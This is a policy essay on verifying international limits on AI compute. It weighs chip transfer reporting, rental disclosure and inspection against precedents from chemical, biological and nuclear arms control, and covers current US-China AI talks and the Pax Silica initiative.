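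Compliance will be laborious. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects operators will need to measure TPP reliably across all their customers, and operators may have to renegotiate contracts to find out who those customers serve. BIS has made some allowances, including the recommender exclusion and 30 days for shipments already under way. It has not exempted American-run data centres in other countries, so even a large American cloud company must apply these checks abroad.

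China has protested too. The rule restricts companies according to where they or their parents have their headquarters, so a Chinese-owned firm in Singapore faces more scrutiny than a Japanese competitor doing the same work there. BIS defends this by arguing that rented computing power can train models that help with weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. That explains why the United States wants the control, but it gives China no reason to cooperate. A reciprocal agreement would at least have to apply to American companies that rent chips abroad.

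### What Malaysia would and wouldn't know

Malaysia is under pressure from both sides because its data centres need American chips and have Chinese customers. BIS has named it as one of five countries with a high risk of diversion. It has also warned that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip controls.

The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's planned disclosure law would cover electricity use as well as GPU imports. However, the duty would apply only to chips under US export controls, so an operator could leave Huawei's Ascend chips out of its disclosure. The electricity figures might reveal some of these chips if a site drew far more power than its declared chips needed.

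Suppose a data centre in Johor declares 5,000 H100s and an average load of 8 megawatts. The two figures are consistent, because 5,000 busy H100s and their cooling need about that much power. Both figures would be the same whether a Chinese company rented 600 of the chips, which is below the American threshold, or 4,000, which is more than five times the threshold. The Malaysian ministry would know how large the site was and that it was busy, but not who its customers were.

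The American rule gives operators a strong commercial reason to change the confidentiality agreements that keep those names secret, but the information would go to their suppliers and, on request, to BIS. The US government could learn more about the tenants of a data centre in Johor than the Malaysian government knows. To get the same information, Malaysia would have to demand customer records under its own law or ask the United States to share what it collects.

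The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company with about 50,000 unexplained GPUs, illustrates why counting chips would not be enough to verify declarations of compute use. The Vanguard USA cites a TechCrunch report that the US government has wanted to put Megaspeed on a restricted list. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

Megaspeed reportedly imported 136,000 GPUs and is suspected of smuggling them to China. If inspectors found all of them where they were supposed to be, that would be convincing evidence against smuggling, but it would not show who was using them. If they were all H100s, a Chinese customer could exceed the new American threshold by renting slightly more than half a per cent of them. To rule that out, investigators would need the company's customer list, and they would need to know who owned each customer and for whom it was working.

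### Could governments report rentals to one another?

Governments could treat a rental as a transfer. The host country would report how much capacity its data centres rented to companies from each foreign country, and the customers' governments would report how much their companies rented abroad. A secretariat could then compare the two figures, as it would for shipments of chips. No such exchange of reports exists, but it would require only contracts and bills, and operators could keep their records of individual computing jobs private.

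The reports would have to include dates as well as quantities. The Shenzhen company rented 1,500 chips for four months, which gave it 23.7 million TPP while the contract lasted. Averaged over a year, the same rental comes to 500 chips, or 7.9 million TPP, and looks modest. A report for each contract, with its start date, end date and the greatest capacity available at once, would avoid understating the rental in this way.

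Resellers would cause more trouble. If the Shenzhen company rents through a broker in Singapore, the Malaysian operator may truthfully report a Singaporean customer, while China reports a rental in Malaysia. The two governments would have to agree on whether to record the company that signed the contract, its ultimate parent or the company that benefits from the work. BIS tries to include all three, so its rule needs extensive checks. The governments could start by recording the ultimate parent, which is easier to establish, but they would then miss cases where a start-up trains models for somebody else.

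Money usually crosses the border even when no chip does, so payment records offer another check. Governments already collect some of this information. For example, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis surveys companies about the services they trade with foreigners, as a notice in the same issue of the Federal Register describes. But a payment is a poor measure of compute. A bill of $8.6 million would cover 1,500 H100s for four months at $2 an hour each, or only 1,000 at $3. A company that rents from its own foreign subsidiary can also set almost any price.

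Matched rental reports would be most useful for checking small customers. If a country's companies had no large stock of chips at home and rented only 100 H100s abroad for a year, they could not have reached 10^25 operations even at full 8-bit speed. Other governments could also add larger rentals to their estimates of what a country's companies could have trained.

For the Shenzhen company, verifiers would learn only its name, the quantity of chips and the four-month rental period. The company could have used the chips for one forbidden run, several smaller ones or product recommendations for online shoppers. Only the job records in Malaysia, or measurements inside the data centre, could show which. The Malaysian government might be willing to give access to the records, but they would contain a Chinese company's secrets, so an agreement would probably need China's consent as well.

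## How much inspection will governments accept?

Supporters of transfer reporting think governments will agree to little beyond it. If they are right, an agreement on AI compute has to be limited to cross-border transfers, however little that allows it to verify. Three earlier negotiations, on chemical weapons, biological weapons and the material used in nuclear bombs, offer a test of this view because states argued in each over how far verification should reach.

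### Chemical weapons and managed access

In April 1984 the American vice-president, George H. W. Bush, presented a draft treaty in Geneva that would have let inspectors enter suspected chemical weapons sites at short notice. The Soviet Union objected that this was a licence to spy. It also complained that the strictest rules applied to government-owned sites, a category that included nearly every Soviet factory but left out much of American industry. Some observers suspected that the American government expected the Soviets to refuse.

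In August 1987 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, accepted inspections that no state could refuse. American officials then had to consider what foreign inspectors might see at secret American military sites, and by 1991 they were asking for weaker rules. Britain had meanwhile rehearsed inspections at its military bases and found that a host could hide a good deal without making the visit pointless. Negotiators based the compromise on this idea, called managed access, which means inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to compliance.

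Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which governments finished negotiating in 1992, any party can request a "challenge inspection" of any place in another party's territory. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. The host can't refuse, but it can remove papers, switch off computers, cover equipment and limit chemical tests to checking whether listed substances are present. It can also ask inspectors to choose a sample of buildings to inspect instead of opening all of them. If it withholds something, it has to make every reasonable effort to show in another way that it is complying.

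The United States, Russia and China all joined on these terms, so great powers have at least once accepted more than reports about trade.

No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention since it took effect in 1997, although governments have accused one another of breaking it. A state that asks for one may have to reveal how it learned of the site, and it risks a request in return. If the inspectors found nothing, the accused government would appear innocent even if it had hidden the evidence. The United States' 1998 law on the Convention also lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, a right that the treaty does not contain.

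Routine inspections have a much better record. OPCW inspectors have visited declared chemical plants thousands of times, including plants in China and the United States, to check that the declarations are accurate. The American chemical industry supported the Convention after taking part in trial inspections and helping to shape the rules on confidential information. The Convention is good evidence that companies with trade secrets can accept foreign inspectors at declared sites. No one yet knows how a government would behave if foreigners asked to enter a secret military site.

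### The biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a class of weapons but did not provide for routine inspections. In 1995 its parties began negotiating a protocol to add them. By the spring of 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had produced a draft of about 200 pages. It would have required states to declare their biodefence programmes, high-security laboratories and vaccine plants. A new organisation would have visited a random selection of these sites and could have investigated suspected violations anywhere.

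Britain and other European states wanted regular visits. American drug companies opposed them, and American negotiators spent years trying to narrow what states would have to declare and what visitors could see. China, Iran and several other countries were also wary of intrusive visits and wanted Western states to loosen their export controls on biological equipment.

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft protocol and said that no redrafting would make it acceptable. He argued that it would not help verify compliance or deter countries that wanted biological weapons, and that it would put military and commercial secrets at risk. That December the United States tried to end the negotiating mandate, and the parties suspended their review conference for a year. They never resumed talks on the protocol.

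US negotiators had helped to weaken the visits that Washington then called ineffective. The United States also had secrets to protect. In September 2001 American journalists revealed that US agencies had secretly built a small germ plant from commercially available parts, to see whether terrorists could do the same. Officials considered the project defensive and therefore legal, but other governments might have disagreed if the United States had declared it.

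Mahley's technical argument was still serious. A laboratory can grow a large quantity of bacteria from a tiny sample within days, using the same equipment that makes vaccines, so a visitor who finds nothing suspicious learns little about what the laboratory could produce next month. Verification has since returned to the agenda. In 2022 the parties set up a working group whose subjects include verification, and in September 2025 Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the ban with an AI verification system. Neither step has led to inspections yet.

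### Existing stocks of nuclear material

A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. In 1993 the UN General Assembly asked for a verifiable treaty to ban further production of this material for weapons. Two years later the Conference on Disarmament, a forum in Geneva that works by consensus, agreed on a mandate for the talks. The mandate left open whether the treaty would cover material that states already had, and delegations could raise the question once talks began.

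The United States, Russia, Britain, France and India wanted the ban on fissile material to cover only new production. Pakistan, Egypt and others wanted it to include existing stocks. Suppose one state has 1,000 kg of plutonium and its rival has 300 kg. A ban on new production would preserve the 700 kg difference almost indefinitely, because weapons-grade plutonium takes about 24,000 years to lose half its radioactivity. Pakistan believes it would be the state with the smaller stock and India the one with the larger.

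In July 2004 the Bush administration announced that it still wanted a ban on producing fissile material for weapons but no longer thought effective verification was realistically achievable. It argued that inspections thorough enough to be useful would endanger national security, cost so much that many states would refuse them, and still leave doubts about compliance. Its 2006 draft treaty contained no international inspections and left states to monitor one another by their own means.

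Barack Obama restored American support for verification in 2009, and the Conference agreed to start work. Pakistan then blocked the talks over existing stocks and has done so ever since. The American objection to inspections therefore delayed the talks for about five years, while the dispute over what to count has lasted three decades.

The same dispute should be easier to settle for AI chips. Chips become outdated within years, so even a register that left out all existing chips could soon cover most capacity. A reporting agreement also wouldn't ban any state from catching up. But if the register covered only transfers, a state that imports its chips could complain, much as Pakistan does, that the rules favor countries that already have what they need or can make it themselves.

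### Seeing too much and seeing too little

In both 2001 and 2004, the Bush administration argued that inspectors' visits would expose secrets and that a cheat could still escape detection. These objections are hard to answer together because governments usually protect secrets by limiting inspectors' access, which makes cheating easier to hide.

The chemical negotiators partly resolved the conflict between inspection and secrecy because they could separate the evidence inspectors needed from the secrets companies wanted to protect. A test that shows only whether a nerve agent is present doesn't reveal the recipe for a new pesticide. This doesn't fully explain why one treaty succeeded and the other failed, since the end of the Cold War and industry support also helped the chemical talks, but it is the part of the explanation that matters most for data centres.

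Managed access would work well for counting chips. A host could switch off the screens, cover the network equipment and let inspectors read the serial numbers of servers they had picked at random. The inspectors would learn the number and type of chips at the site, but nothing about the models on them.

Letting the host cover sensitive items works badly for finding out what the chips have done, because inspectors would need to see the job logs, code and saved models that the host would cover. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that would report only whether a job obeyed the rules, which is meant to be the equivalent of the chemical test. Until somebody builds one, a government can reasonably say that inspectors checking how chips were used would see too much.

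A delay before inspection makes it easier to hide logs than hardware. Under the chemical rules, a host gets at least 12 hours' warning before inspectors arrive in the country and can take up to another 108 hours to let them in, which is five days in total with the minimum warning. An operator could delete the logs of a forbidden run in minutes. A data centre with 10,000 H100s, however, has 1,250 eight-chip servers, which weigh some 160 tonnes in total at about 130 kg each. Moving them would take a convoy of lorries, and the chemical rules require the host to start recording vehicles that leave the site soon after the inspectors land.

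The opposite objection, that a regime reveals too little, is strongest against transfer reporting. A senator opposed to an agreement with China could fairly ask why the United States should disclose its purchases from Taiwan in return for figures that could not reveal a forbidden training run. The senator could add that the reports might reassure people who should stay worried.

Defenders of transfer reporting can argue that it places little burden on states, so it is worthwhile even if it doesn't achieve much. This argument is persuasive as long as states declare only shipments, not how they use compute.

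Compute is also easier to inspect than biology in one respect, because nobody can grow 10,000 chips from a sample. A count of chips is therefore better evidence of what a country could do than a count of laboratory equipment would be. But chips, like laboratory equipment, can do both permitted and forbidden work, so the American argument of 2001 would return as soon as inspectors tried to draw conclusions about how the chips were used.

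### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China, the most important governments here, are currently discussing measures weaker than transfer reporting. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September 2026. According to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, the two countries set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. The quoted passages contain nothing about declaring chips or compute use.

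Trump played down the talks beforehand. He wrote on social media that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and claimed that China did too, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi called instead for keeping AI "always under human control". After the summit, Trump told reporters that the United States was at least a year ahead and that a leader doesn't share. "I'm not looking to open it up," he said, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

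Trump's remark seems to have been about sharing American technology, so it is not a formal refusal of inspections. But the same reasoning would easily apply to inspections, because the leading country has the most to lose if an inspector copies something. VOA reports that at the Asia-Pacific summit in November, Trump also said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, as saying in a speech on 10 November that he expected the dialogue to include exchanges of best practices for testing advanced models before release. These exchanges would concern the models more directly than any transfer report would, but the two sides could explain their testing methods without showing each other their models. The incident channel was not yet working in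 mid-November. Sources told Reuters that senior officials still relied largely on contacting each other directly, according to VOA.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, for an hour in Shenzhen. Afterwards Beijing called for closer coordination on AI safety but did not mention American chip controls, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The newspaper says the scope of the incident channel is still unclear. George Chen of The Asia Group, an analyst it interviewed, thought the two governments might prefer to start with something easier, such as farm trade.

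In Shenzhen the leaders also reached their unwritten understanding on human involvement in military decisions, which Bessent described in a television interview. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The commitment covers use and, like the 1972 ban on biological weapons, has no verification, which presumably made it easier to agree on.

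The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the second session of the US-China AI dialogue was due on 27 November. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng had led the first in September, and officials prepared the second through the two countries' economic and trade talks. Neither government is known to have published any results from the second session. The two presidents were expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, shortly before the countries' trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

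### Why chips are the hard part

The trade in AI chips is one of the hardest subjects between the United States and China, but supporters of transfer reporting assume that trade is the easy subject because governments already regulate it.

The United States published its rule on remote access three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The next day, China's Commerce Ministry accused it of abusing export controls and threatened countermeasures if it persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", in the words of Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*, meaning that the United States applies its law to business between China and other countries.

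If China agreed to report its chip imports, it would have to either disclose smuggled chips, which would help American investigators find the people who sold them, or leave those chips out and file a false report from the first year. The United States could resolve this problem by promising not to use the reports to enforce its export controls, but Congress has been moving towards stricter enforcement and would probably object.

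There is also little legal trade to report. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had placed few orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip they can buy with a licence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If both governments honestly reported licensed sales and nothing else, their figures might match but cover almost none of the chips that worry either side.

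Transfer reporting may therefore be more than the United States and China can negotiate at present. A more intrusive check could be less controversial. A duty to declare large data centres, but not where their chips came from, would reveal more about each country's computing without requiring China to incriminate its own suppliers or recognise American export controls. However, it would expose military sites that transfer reports would not, and nobody has shown that Beijing would prefer it.

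### Pax Silica

Friendly governments would find it easier to exchange transfer reports. Many of the countries that make AI chips, or host large numbers of them, already belong to Pax Silica, the American-led initiative on technology supply chains that produced the San Francisco Declaration of November 2026. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean counts 24 countries in the wider group, plus the European Union and Taiwan. Taiwan would be hard to fit into a UN register, but it already takes part in this group.

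Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces a declaration in which ten governments describe the technologies and infrastructure they want to protect and call this protection "a shared endeavor". The declaration does not require anyone to report or inspect anything. The governments stress cooperation on enforcing their own policies and decide to set up working groups. One of the five proposed groups would deal with AI supply chains and another with "supply chain security hubs". Either could in principle start an exchange of chip records.

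The declaration's text does not support Business Today's report that it commits signatories to stronger safeguards against theft and illicit transfer. The newspaper also reports that Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, expects the agreement to help governments share information on where their supply chains need diversifying. That information would show which suppliers a country depends on, but an official trying to match shipments would need quantities and dates.

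Secrecy could be a problem even among friendly governments. The signatories' definition of critical infrastructure includes ports and logistics networks whose data would cause significant harm if exposed without permission. An agreed exchange of reports would be authorized, but governments that treat shipping data as a security matter will probably want to keep the reports inside the group, which would prevent China from using them to check anyone's declaration.

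The membership also has gaps. Of the five countries the United States considers at high risk of diverting chips, only Singapore signed the declaration. Chinese officials dislike the arrangement. Mao Ning of the Foreign Ministry said that China opposes "closed, exclusive groupings" in AI, according to VOA.

Exchanging transfer records within Pax Silica would still be useful. It could show which chips had gone missing between Taiwan and their buyers, and officials would learn which fields cause mismatches before they had to argue about them with a rival. The exchange would work as joint enforcement against smugglers, but it could serve as verification between rivals only if it gave China something to check in return.

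### Do first steps lead to further ones?

AI verification researchers mostly order their proposals by what is technically feasible, but a diplomat would more likely start with the measures governments object to least. The table lists four stages for AI chips in that order, with the closest precedent for each.

| Stage | Closest precedent | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Governments report each transfer | UN Register of Conventional Arms, 1991 | Reports on production and holdings are still voluntary |
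| Importers confirm shipments on request | Nuclear export reports under the Additional Protocol, 1997 | States accepted these in the same package as wider inspections |
| Inspectors count a sample of chips at declared sites | Routine visits to chemical plants, 1997 | Thousands of visits, which governments broadly accept |
| Inspectors enter a suspected site under managed access | Chemical challenge inspections, 1997 | No known request |

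Only the first of these precedents began as a modest step that states hoped to build on, and they have not built on it. The chemical rules came into force as a single package, so they are not evidence for or against starting small.

Nuclear safeguards are the best example of inspection powers growing over time, but their last expansion came only after inspectors had missed Iraq's secret programme. By then the IAEA already had trained inspectors and legal agreements, and everyone could see the failure. A transfer register for chips would start with none of these. Its failures might also stay hidden, because a state that trained a forbidden model on declared chips would leave no discrepancy in the transfer records.

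The biological convention is a cautionary example that more closely resembles the arms register. In 1986 its parties agreed to exchange yearly information on high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease, and in 1991 they added biodefence programmes and vaccine plants. In most years since then, fewer than half of them have taken part. Since the protocol failed, these voluntary forms have been the only regular declarations under the treaty. The United States rejected the protocol for reasons unrelated to the forms, but the forms had done little in 15 years to make inspections more acceptable.

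The case for starting small with AI is in one respect stronger than it was for the diplomats of 1991, because checks on use would be most intrusive now, while inspectors still need extra access to make up for immature technology. If engineers can build the neutral data centre or secure meters, later checks might reveal fewer secrets. Governments could then reasonably report only transfers for a few years while their laboratories develop the technology for checking use. This argument depends on somebody funding that work and testing the results against skilled attackers, and a register of shipments would not oblige anyone to do either.

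Drafters could also make later stages harder to avoid. Every extension of the arms register needed fresh agreement, whereas a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention goes ahead unless enough states vote to stop it. A chip agreement could apply the convention's rule to its own timetable. For example, importers would begin confirming shipments in the second year, and officials would begin sampling serial numbers at ports in the third, unless three-quarters of the parties voted to stop the stage in question.

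Governments that disliked the later stages would notice the clause and might not sign. They would probably object less to import confirmation and counts at ports than to any inspection inside a data centre, because customs officers already inspect shipments. Drafters should include those two duties in the first agreement if they can, even if that delays it by a year, because the arms register has shown how long states may wait for a second agreement.
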